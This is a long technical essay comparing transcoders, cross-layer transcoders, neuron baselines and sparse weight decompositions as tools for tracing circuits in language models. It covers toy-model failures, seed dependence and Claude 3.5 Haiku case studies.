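The results for different dictionary sizes are the most relevant to the bet. As CLTs for 18L grew, their reconstruction error fell and their graph scores rose. The direction of their responses to perturbations stayed about as accurate, with signs of a slight decline in the largest dictionaries, but the size of the responses became less accurate. Frozen normalisation alone can't explain this trend, because it applies to dictionaries of every size. A larger dictionary has more inactive features that a perturbation might switch on, which could make its response too large, though Ameisen and colleagues don't test this. The decline in directional accuracy is small and comes from one small model. Even so, a large reduction in reconstruction error brought no gain in mechanistic faithfulness, which is evidence against using one as a proxy for the other.

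PLTs gave broadly similar results. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLTs it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate less in the CLT because its paths are shorter. The advantage of CLTs is less clear in these perturbation tests than in replacement score.

These results also depend on the kind of perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tried random directions, features' encoder vectors, and changes to features in earlier layers. They consider the last the most realistic. Random directions may fall where the model is inactive, and the replacement model is most sensitive to perturbations along encoder vectors.

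A poor comparison may have made SAE errors look more harmful than they are. Earlier work found that these errors do far more damage than random changes of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) identifies a flaw in some of the random directions used for comparison and proposes better ones. Compared with these, the errors no longer seem abnormally damaging, though the result varies by layer.

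### A transcoder that memorises

In a language model, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a mismatch is hard to diagnose. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers choose the mechanism themselves. Olah uses a single layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Each input $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each input.

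Olah then makes one input much more common than chance would allow. This repeated point, $\mathbf{p}$, has a 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When it makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an extra "datapoint feature", which contributes

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. The feature recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$, while the ordinary features for those three positions shift so that they stay off. The original layer does nothing special with this input. The transcoder has memorised it because one active feature is cheaper than three. Olah found that what determines whether datapoint features form is the product of how often the point repeats and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

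With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature reconstructs $\mathbf{p}$ perfectly, since its activation is $3 - 2 = 1$. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the true output becomes (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.9 and it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder gives the right answer on the repeated point for the wrong reason, since each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

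The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input, makes this visible. For the first three positions at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the original layer and of this transcoder are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{T} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore proposes "Jacobian matching", which adds the squared difference between these matrices to the training loss. In this example the difference is 6, although the reconstruction error is zero. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be far too expensive, but a random vector $\mathbf{v}$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, gives the same quantity on average:

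$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_T\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\left[\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_T\mathbf{v}\|^2\right].$$

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Each product on the right takes little compute. With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated positions remained slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching has at least two weaknesses. First, a transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially, using features with large weights and very negative offsets. These change the Jacobian a lot but barely activate, so they incur little sparsity penalty. Second, if a model uses superposition to spread one feature across ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones unrelated to it. An exact match would copy the unrelated components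 too, so Olah recommends matching the Jacobian more closely but not perfectly. The note describes itself as very preliminary, and its experiments cover only the absolute-value task. However, real training text contains many repeated passages, so the conditions for this kind of memorisation are common.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's example involves a single layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a failure that only a CLT can have. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute

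$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLPs and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has one neuron, which fires only when both pairs differ:

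$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so the true circuit is unambiguous. The inputs determine $e$ through $h$, which determine $i$.

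The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLT for the second MLP learned to read $e$ to $h$, as the real neuron does. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote directly to both MLP outputs. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. The CLT's graph would therefore show $i$ coming directly from $a$ to $d$, without $e$ to $h$.

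A CLT could also represent the true circuit, since it can do everything that PLTs can. It learned the shortcut because the loss favours it. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but the true circuit needs an extra active feature in the second layer whenever the expression is true. The shortcut instead gives existing features an additional decoder vector. TopK doesn't penalise this, because it only counts active features. The original CLT penalty penalises it only slightly, because it uses the length of the joined decoder vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while the separate lengths add up to $N$. For 16 layers that is 4 instead of 16, and the tanh in the penalty reduces the increase further.

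The same pressure can affect other methods. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports evidence of misleading circuits in language models trained to have few nonzero weights. It warns against judging explanations only by how small a circuit is and how well it performs the task.

### Does the same thing happen in language models?

If CLTs tend to skip steps, their activity should concentrate in early layers, because features there can write to all later layers. The paper with the Boolean example reports this pattern in GPT-2 small, using JumpReLU CLTs and PLTs trained on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs' active features were spread fairly evenly across layers.

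Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK rule also doesn't penalise extra decoder vectors, but their CLT was more active in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base than in the first.

The researchers also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B. Contributions to the output accumulated steadily over the layers with PLTs, while nearly all of them came from the first two layers with a CLT. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the PLTs and the CLT came from different teams, and a CLT is supposed to use early features for information that later layers merely repeat. Early concentration alone therefore can't show that the CLT has skipped a genuine step.

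Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in a list. The second group also fired outside the licence, on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing this group made the model predict "selling" in the MIT licence and pushed the model towards words like "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence.

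The CLT graph had no counterpart to these grammatical features. Its features for "sell" drew mainly on the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text. The PLT graph suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar and adds a correction from memorisation.

Steering doesn't establish which account is right. The features the researchers steered are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so their effect on the output is largely direct. The experiment shows that these directions influence the form of the verb, but not that the model normally reaches its prediction through them. The researchers accept that the PLTs may have invented intermediate structure and the CLT may be right in this case. They also caution that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

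### When a skipped step matters

Readers of an online write-up of the Boolean study questioned whether the CLT's shortcut was a real failure. One said that a single layer could compute the whole function, so a one-step description might be good enough. Another argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new situations, and asked for inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the CLT and the original network give different outputs. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school, and an explanation that confused the two methods would still be wrong.

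The toy network supports a middle position, because the two circuits predict different results for interventions. For the input (1, 1, 1, −1), only $g$ is 1 and $i$ is 0. If a researcher adds 1 to $e$, the original network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1)$ and $i$ becomes 1. The CLT still predicts 0 as long as its unused second-layer features stay off, because its first-layer features have already read the inputs. The CLT is therefore adequate for someone who wants to know only which inputs produce which outputs, but someone who wants to edit or monitor the intermediate step would look in the wrong place if they relied on it.

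The same distinction helps with the Copenhagen example, where the CLT collapsed the PLTs' chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues note that collapsing the chain removes duplicates that a researcher would otherwise have to group by hand, and avoids the risk that one missing feature breaks the trace. They also note that it gives the CLT a different causal structure from the original model. If a researcher erased the Copenhagen signal at layer 4, a real chain of amplifiers would have nothing left to amplify, while the CLT's layer-1 features would keep writing to every later layer.

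For most purposes, that is a reasonable tradeoff for a readable graph, as long as every link in the chain repeats the same information. It is harder to defend when the chain contains different concepts, like the Copenhagen and Denmark features, which reinforce each other in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graph. Going from a city to its country is a step in the reasoning, and feedback between the two could restore one signal after a researcher suppressed the other. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether 18L contains this feedback, so this is only a possible case of unfaithfulness.

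Researchers can test whether a chain of layers only amplifies a signal by blocking what one layer passes to the next. If the layers only amplify, the behaviour should stay mostly intact, because the signal already exists. If a later layer computes something new from an intermediate result, the behaviour should disappear. The Boolean network fails when the link between its two MLPs is cut, so its two steps can't be amplification.

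The researchers who built that network also suggest changes to training. One is to base the penalty on the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to more layers raises the penalty proportionally. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That may be because tanh was already close to its maximum, so a longer decoder added almost nothing to the penalty, or because the penalty is not the main cause. Another suggestion is to let features write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. But features could still skip short computations, and long chains of repetition would return.

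### Geometry that sparse features break up

Transcoders can also change a mechanism without skipping steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that they can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's representations. Their example is addition, where attribution graphs show lookup tables rather than the number helix.

Suppose a model adds numbers by representing each last digit as an angle, with 36 degrees per unit. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324, and their sum, 540 degrees, points in the same direction as 180 degrees, or 5. The same rule works for every pair of digits. A transcoder can give the same answers with a lookup table, using separate features for separate combinations, such as a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The two methods may be impossible to tell apart on whole numbers. But if a researcher rotated the representation of 6 halfway towards 7, the rule would give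 an angle halfway between 5 and 6, while the lookup table might stay at 5 until another feature crossed its threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict between the two accounts. They think Haiku's CLT features represent coarse and fine versions of the same method, and that some closely resemble the repeating patterns the helix predicts. Other important features, such as one for sums beginning with 95, don't fit those patterns. They note that the helix account is an approximation with some error, so the CLT features may capture something that the helix account omits. They also accept that some of the CLT's harder-to-interpret features could be artefacts of periodic structure in the model.

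Olah would count much of this as a problem of simplicity. If many separate features approximate a curved structure accurately, the explanation is still true, but it is longer than necessary and takes researchers more effort. That defence works only if the approximation also holds under perturbation, and matching the original model's outputs doesn't guarantee that it will.

The broken geometry also makes it harder to learn general rules from graphs that each cover a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that the interpretability company Goodfire ran into this problem when it used CLTs to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features worked only for starting years close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. The resulting explanation differed from an earlier account of the same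 mechanism, probably because training for sparsity favours such narrow features.

The same doubt applies to how models find rhymes. To rhyme with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated feature for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models actually combine several rough cues or the transcoder has split a single mechanism into several features.

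## Comparisons with the model's own neurons and with other decompositions

If a transcoder can split one mechanism into several features, it is useful to compare it with the model's neurons, which certainly exist in the model. Keeping only an MLP's most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero gives a sparse baseline that requires no training. Any fidelity a transcoder has beyond this baseline comes from its dictionary.

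In 2025 that contribution looked large. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same number of active units, thresholded neurons did worse than PLTs and CLTs on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and reached a different conclusion. Piotrowski works at Anthropic, where the method originated, and Shabalin took part in its fellowship programme.

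### Pruned neurons with one trained correction

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the study use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = \mathbf{w}_{gate}^{(i)} \cdot \mathbf{x}, \qquad u_i = \mathbf{w}_{up}^{(i)} \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU, so when $g_i$ is large and positive, the activation is close to the product $g_i u_i$. That product can be rewritten as

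$$g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}(g_i + u_i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(g_i - u_i)^2.$$

A large positive activation therefore means that the input points strongly along $\mathbf{w}_{up} + \mathbf{w}_{gate}$, and a large negative activation means that it points along $\mathbf{w}_{gate} - \mathbf{w}_{up}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and keep the 32 to 128 most active units in a layer. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 signed units.

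Pruning alone works badly on this model. The FVU exceeds 1, so the pruned neurons do worse than a constant output would. The researchers therefore trained a single matrix $W$ and an offset $\mathbf{b}$ for each layer to correct the pruned output. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes, the corrected output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{b}.$$

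The second form shows that the correction only changes what each neuron writes and, unlike a skip connection, does not add a dense path around the readable units. The correction is also small. For Gemma 3 4B, $W$ has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,144 features.

With this correction, the neurons had lower KL than the transcoders across the models tested, although their FVU was still much higher. Adding a skip connection closed much of the gap in FVU but did not lower KL further. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

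The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained the correction to lower both KL and reconstruction error, while the published transcoders were trained on reconstruction alone. Training on KL also lowered KL substantially in Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders, so the training objective could explain some or all of the neurons' lead. A fair test would fine-tune the transcoders in the same way. Still, the result makes low KL weaker evidence for dictionaries, since a few million parameters and the model's own neurons can do so well on it.

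### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also noticed that graphs built from neurons and graphs built from transcoders often contained matching nodes. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with those of a single neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to arise by chance, since two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

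Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of their activity, because they fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. In Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, the figures depend on which layers are counted and how strict the threshold is:

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons per layer | Share of dictionary, two thirds of the way up | Share of activity, same layer | Share of activity, average over later half |
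|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The third and fourth columns use a threshold of 0.6, and the last uses 0.7. The averages over the later half of each model support the claim that neuron features supply around half of the activity in late layers, but they show no steady rise with model size. The share does rise steadily at a single layer, which would suggest that transcoders add less as models grow if the averages showed the same trend.

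Across all 13 open transcoders in the study, the later-half average ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds 50% in seven. Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes for almost every transcoder tested. In the first third, they make up no more than 33%. On Gemma 3 4B, the last-third share stays near 60% even after heavy pruning.

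The typical neuron feature on Gemma 3 4B fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it picks out a subset of the contexts in which the neuron is active. But if a late-layer node only narrows an existing neuron in this way, a researcher could have started from the neuron without using the dictionary.

### Features that recur in a second training run

If the remaining features also correspond to something in the model, a second transcoder trained from different random starting weights should learn them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using different random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

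| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Activity from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

As the dictionary grew to about 32 times its original size, the number of recurring features only slightly more than doubled, ending close to the number of signed neurons in the layer. The share of activity from recurring features fell by more than half. In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the recurring features were neuron features.

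Seed dependence is a serious problem for the strategy of training larger dictionaries. Error falls as a power law as dictionaries grow, but if most of the new features depend on the random seed, the lower error doesn't mean that researchers are getting closer to identifying a fixed set of parts inside the model.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers trained every TopK dictionary for the same 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens, so each feature in the largest one was trained on far fewer examples. Second, two dictionaries can contain different features and still describe the same structure. If a model represents dates around a circle, one run might place its features at the first of each month and another at the fifteenth. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility for the features that don't recur but don't test it.

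The activation function matters even more. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the recurring features therefore can't be copies of neurons, and nobody has explained what they are. Since Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs and Google's Gemma 3 transcoders both use JumpReLU, the TopK results may not apply to the dictionaries that matter most for circuit tracing.

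### Features that barely move in training

Another test compares each trained feature with its random starting point. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, neuron features ended almost at right angles to their starting directions. For the other features, the median cosine similarity between the trained and starting encoder directions was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. What a feature represents depends partly on chance when it stays this close to its random starting direction.

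JumpReLU again gave a different result. Shabalin and Piotrowski had saved the starting weights for only one JumpReLU run. In that run, most working features had rotated far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

The researchers then initialized the encoders at neuron directions plus some noise, instead of at random directions. In a dictionary of 256,000 features, the share whose encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features. Very different dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same MLP equally well, so finding the one that matches the model's mechanism requires a test other than the loss.

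### Responses to small changes

The Jacobian, which Olah proposed matching during training, provides such a test. Let $\mathbf{e}_f$ be the encoder vector of feature $f$ and $\mathbf{d}_f$ its decoder vector. The transcoder's Jacobian on one token is a sum over the active features:

$$J_T = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} \mathbf{d}_f\,\mathbf{e}_f^\top.$$

Since each feature contributes its own term, researchers can sum the terms for any group of features and measure the cosine similarity between that sum and the MLP's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this measure from Anthropic's work on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, an alternative to transcoders. In these mixtures, each active unit applies a matrix instead of writing a fixed vector.

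On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. Its neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Late layers in five other Gemma 3 transcoders showed the same pattern. Pruned neurons, with no correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in these late layers.

Part of that advantage comes from the measure itself, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from individual neurons, and a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. As Olah pointed out, under superposition the MLP's Jacobian also contains unrelated effects, so a feature for a single concept could score poorly even if it were correct. The result is good evidence that most transcoder features don't respond to small changes as the MLP does, but weaker evidence that those features are wrong.

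A case study on arithmetic suggests that imperfect copies can also matter. Removing 28 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, 63 closely aligned with those neurons and 24 less so. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, while removing the 63 alone lowered it only to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But if those 24 did nothing, removing all 87 should have left accuracy at about 75%. The 24 may act as a backup for the 63, which removing one group at a time would not reveal.

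### What transcoders add

The same study contains good evidence that dictionaries capture concepts that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. This was true for 75.6% of pairs using Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, but for almost none using the model's own neurons.

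The neurons still contain the information, as superposition predicts. A classifier reading eight neurons could detect the pairs almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Some transcoders miss most such concepts. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder had a matching feature for only 2.6% of pairs, and one trained with a more elaborate objective had a match for 21.7%.

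When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in a late layer (layer 22) become active. One also fires on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder combined these neurons, with small contributions from others, into features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". One such feature is much more useful to someone reading a graph than three ambiguous neurons.

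Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features when they are only moderately active. The researchers showed a language model examples of text that activated each of two units, then asked it which unit a new example belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range.

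At 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders had higher graph replacement scores than the model's neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. These results, from 30 prompts, suggest that a good dictionary still lets a researcher trace more of the computation than neurons do with the same number of nodes, even where neurons give lower KL divergence.

The challenge to dictionaries is strongest for per-layer transcoders in the later layers of models without mixture-of-experts layers. The tests on seeds and starting weights used a single layer of one model. For CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence, from two open dictionaries. The more a CLT feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful.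 But a CLT feature that correctly summarises a chain of amplifiers over several layers would not resemble one neuron either, so these correlations can't show whether the connections are unfaithful.

### Circuits made of neurons

If dictionaries stop improving, circuit tracing could continue with neurons as the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the attribution methods developed for transcoders directly to neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, the resulting circuits can be as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features, at least in some settings. This is unexpected given Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 baseline.

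Shabalin and Piotrowski built their own neuron circuit in Gemma 3 27B, which often produces apologetic and distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to an impossible puzzle. Starting from a graph of neurons, they had a language model select 41 whose activity seemed related to emotion, then reversed and amplified those neurons' outputs. The share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for frustration fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change. The experiment shows that a neuron graph can lead to a useful intervention, but they did not try the same with a transcoder graph.

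The evidence that neurons are as interpretable as learned features is less convincing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a standard set of SAE benchmarks and found similar scores. One benchmark trains simple classifiers on a few units to detect concepts such as sentiment. On Gemma 2 2B, the full set of neurons scored 0.827, an SAE 0.846 and a transcoder 0.854. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, higher than the 0.768 for the ten most active neurons, so this benchmark can't reveal much about whether units are meaningful.

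The methods differed more in fidelity. Keeping the ten most active neurons explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 64% for the transcoder. However, ten neurons is a severe limit, and Ye and colleagues did not train a correction. They also found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons, and suggest that transcoders may introduce features that the original model lacks. This is compatible with the later finding about neuron features, because Ye and colleagues counted each dictionary feature equally, regardless of how often it fires.

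Neurons may also become more competitive with dictionary methods as models change. In mixture-of-experts models, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, only a few of which run on each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 signed units, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has slightly too few to represent each unit once. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one, it represented only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models. At that width, covering all 40 layers would take about 21 million features, compared with 30 million in the largest Haiku CLT. If dictionary methods don't improve fast enough to handle new models, circuit tracing could still continue with neurons.

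### Factorising the weights

Another way to avoid a learned dictionary is to break up the model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. With $\mathbf{h}$ for the matrix's input, they look for

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{h}W - \mathbf{h}AB\|^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

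where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries and $K$ is the number allowed. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few input dimensions and writes to a few output dimensions. Unlike transcoder features, these units are generally active on every token. The sparsity is in their connections.

The researchers replaced one MLP matrix in each of several models. For comparison, they used transcoders and an adapted form of VPD, a method that learns simple components of the weights and selects among them for each input. The table gives the data each method needed and the resulting rise in cross-entropy loss.

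| Method | GPT-2 small, tokens | Rise in loss | Qwen3.5-27B, tokens | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Narrower transcoder | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 134 million | 0.0004 |
| Wider transcoder | 2.05 million | 0.0010 | 67 million | 0.0007 |
| Adapted VPD | 4.19 million | 0.0009 | 200 million | 0.0018 |

Sparse Weight Decomposition reached about the same fidelity as the transcoder with less than 1% of the data. But the test suits it unusually well, because a single matrix is a linear function whose weights the researchers already have, while the transcoder has to learn that function from examples using sparse features. Yan and colleagues also compared the two methods as replacements for a whole MLP in GPT-2, at about the same loss. Transcoders often did as well or better in that test when the researchers measured circuits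 by the number of units.

The advantage in circuit size also depends on what one counts. In one test, on a task about which of two years is later, a sparse decomposition preserved GPT-2's performance with 12,303 connections, while the narrower transcoder needed 184,320. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder's circuit contained 48 features. The decomposition's units averaged 768 connections, which implies about 16 units. The transcoder's circuit therefore had fifteen times as many connections but only about three times as many components for a researcher to interpret. This sparser decomposition also raised the loss by 0.008, much more than the transcoder did.

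Yan and colleagues also factorised the same matrix into dense factors with no meaningful error, but the resulting circuits needed more connections than those built from sparse factors. Perfect fidelity is easy to achieve when the units don't have to be sparse, so the error figures for weight decompositions and transcoders don't measure progress on the same problem.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The loss was 3.90 before they fine-tuned the nonzero weights and 3.44 after. Unlike a CLT, this replacement covers attention as well as the MLPs. But they fine-tuned it to predict text, and a low loss on text doesn't show that its predictions agree with GPT-2's. The original nonlinearities also remain between the units, so connections through an MLP still change with the input, the problem that transcoders solved.

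These results show that much of the error in transcoders comes from making features sparse. They also give circuit tracing a source of units that take little compute to obtain and cover attention too, although there is little evidence that people can interpret them. Yan and colleagues inspected six units from the circuit for comparing years, and four seemed to respond to numbers or measurements.

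### Parameter decomposition and models trained to be sparse

The original form of VPD, which trains its components to match the whole model's output, never reached the fidelity of the other methods on GPT-2 small, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore changed its objective to local reconstruction, and the VPD figures in the table come from that version. These results come from a competing team that applied VPD to a single matrix, so they are weak grounds for dismissing parameter decomposition.

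Developers could avoid the mismatch by training a model with few nonzero weights from the start, since they would then need no replacement model. One such model, with as many nonzero weights as the full decomposition of GPT-2, reached a loss of 3.45, close to the decomposition's 3.44. It trained on 2.9 billion tokens, while the decomposition used about 21 million on top of GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, removing the parts that the researchers had selected as the sparse model's circuit hardly affected its answers, so sparse weights did not guarantee that the researchers could find the mechanism.

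Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability. Developers are unlikely to build their most capable models this way if it takes that much more compute.

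## What case studies have shown, and the arguments about continuing

As long as developers train dense models, researchers who want to explain them have to work with imperfect replacements. Researchers who use circuit tracing therefore assume that the mechanism they are looking for isn't in the part of the model that the replacement leaves unexplained. They can test this assumption, which an average error figure can't do, through case studies in which they check what they infer from a graph against other evidence.

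The best-known case studies are Lindsey and colleagues' studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They call these existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some context but not how common it is. Even in the successes, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so the results couldn't influence the labels. They put most weight on changes in Haiku's own output, because some effects on internal features are certain to match the graph.

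### Planned rhymes in Haiku

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn fed the features that produced the final word. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

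The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from another poem. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, where Haiku replaced "like" with wording that led towards "habit".

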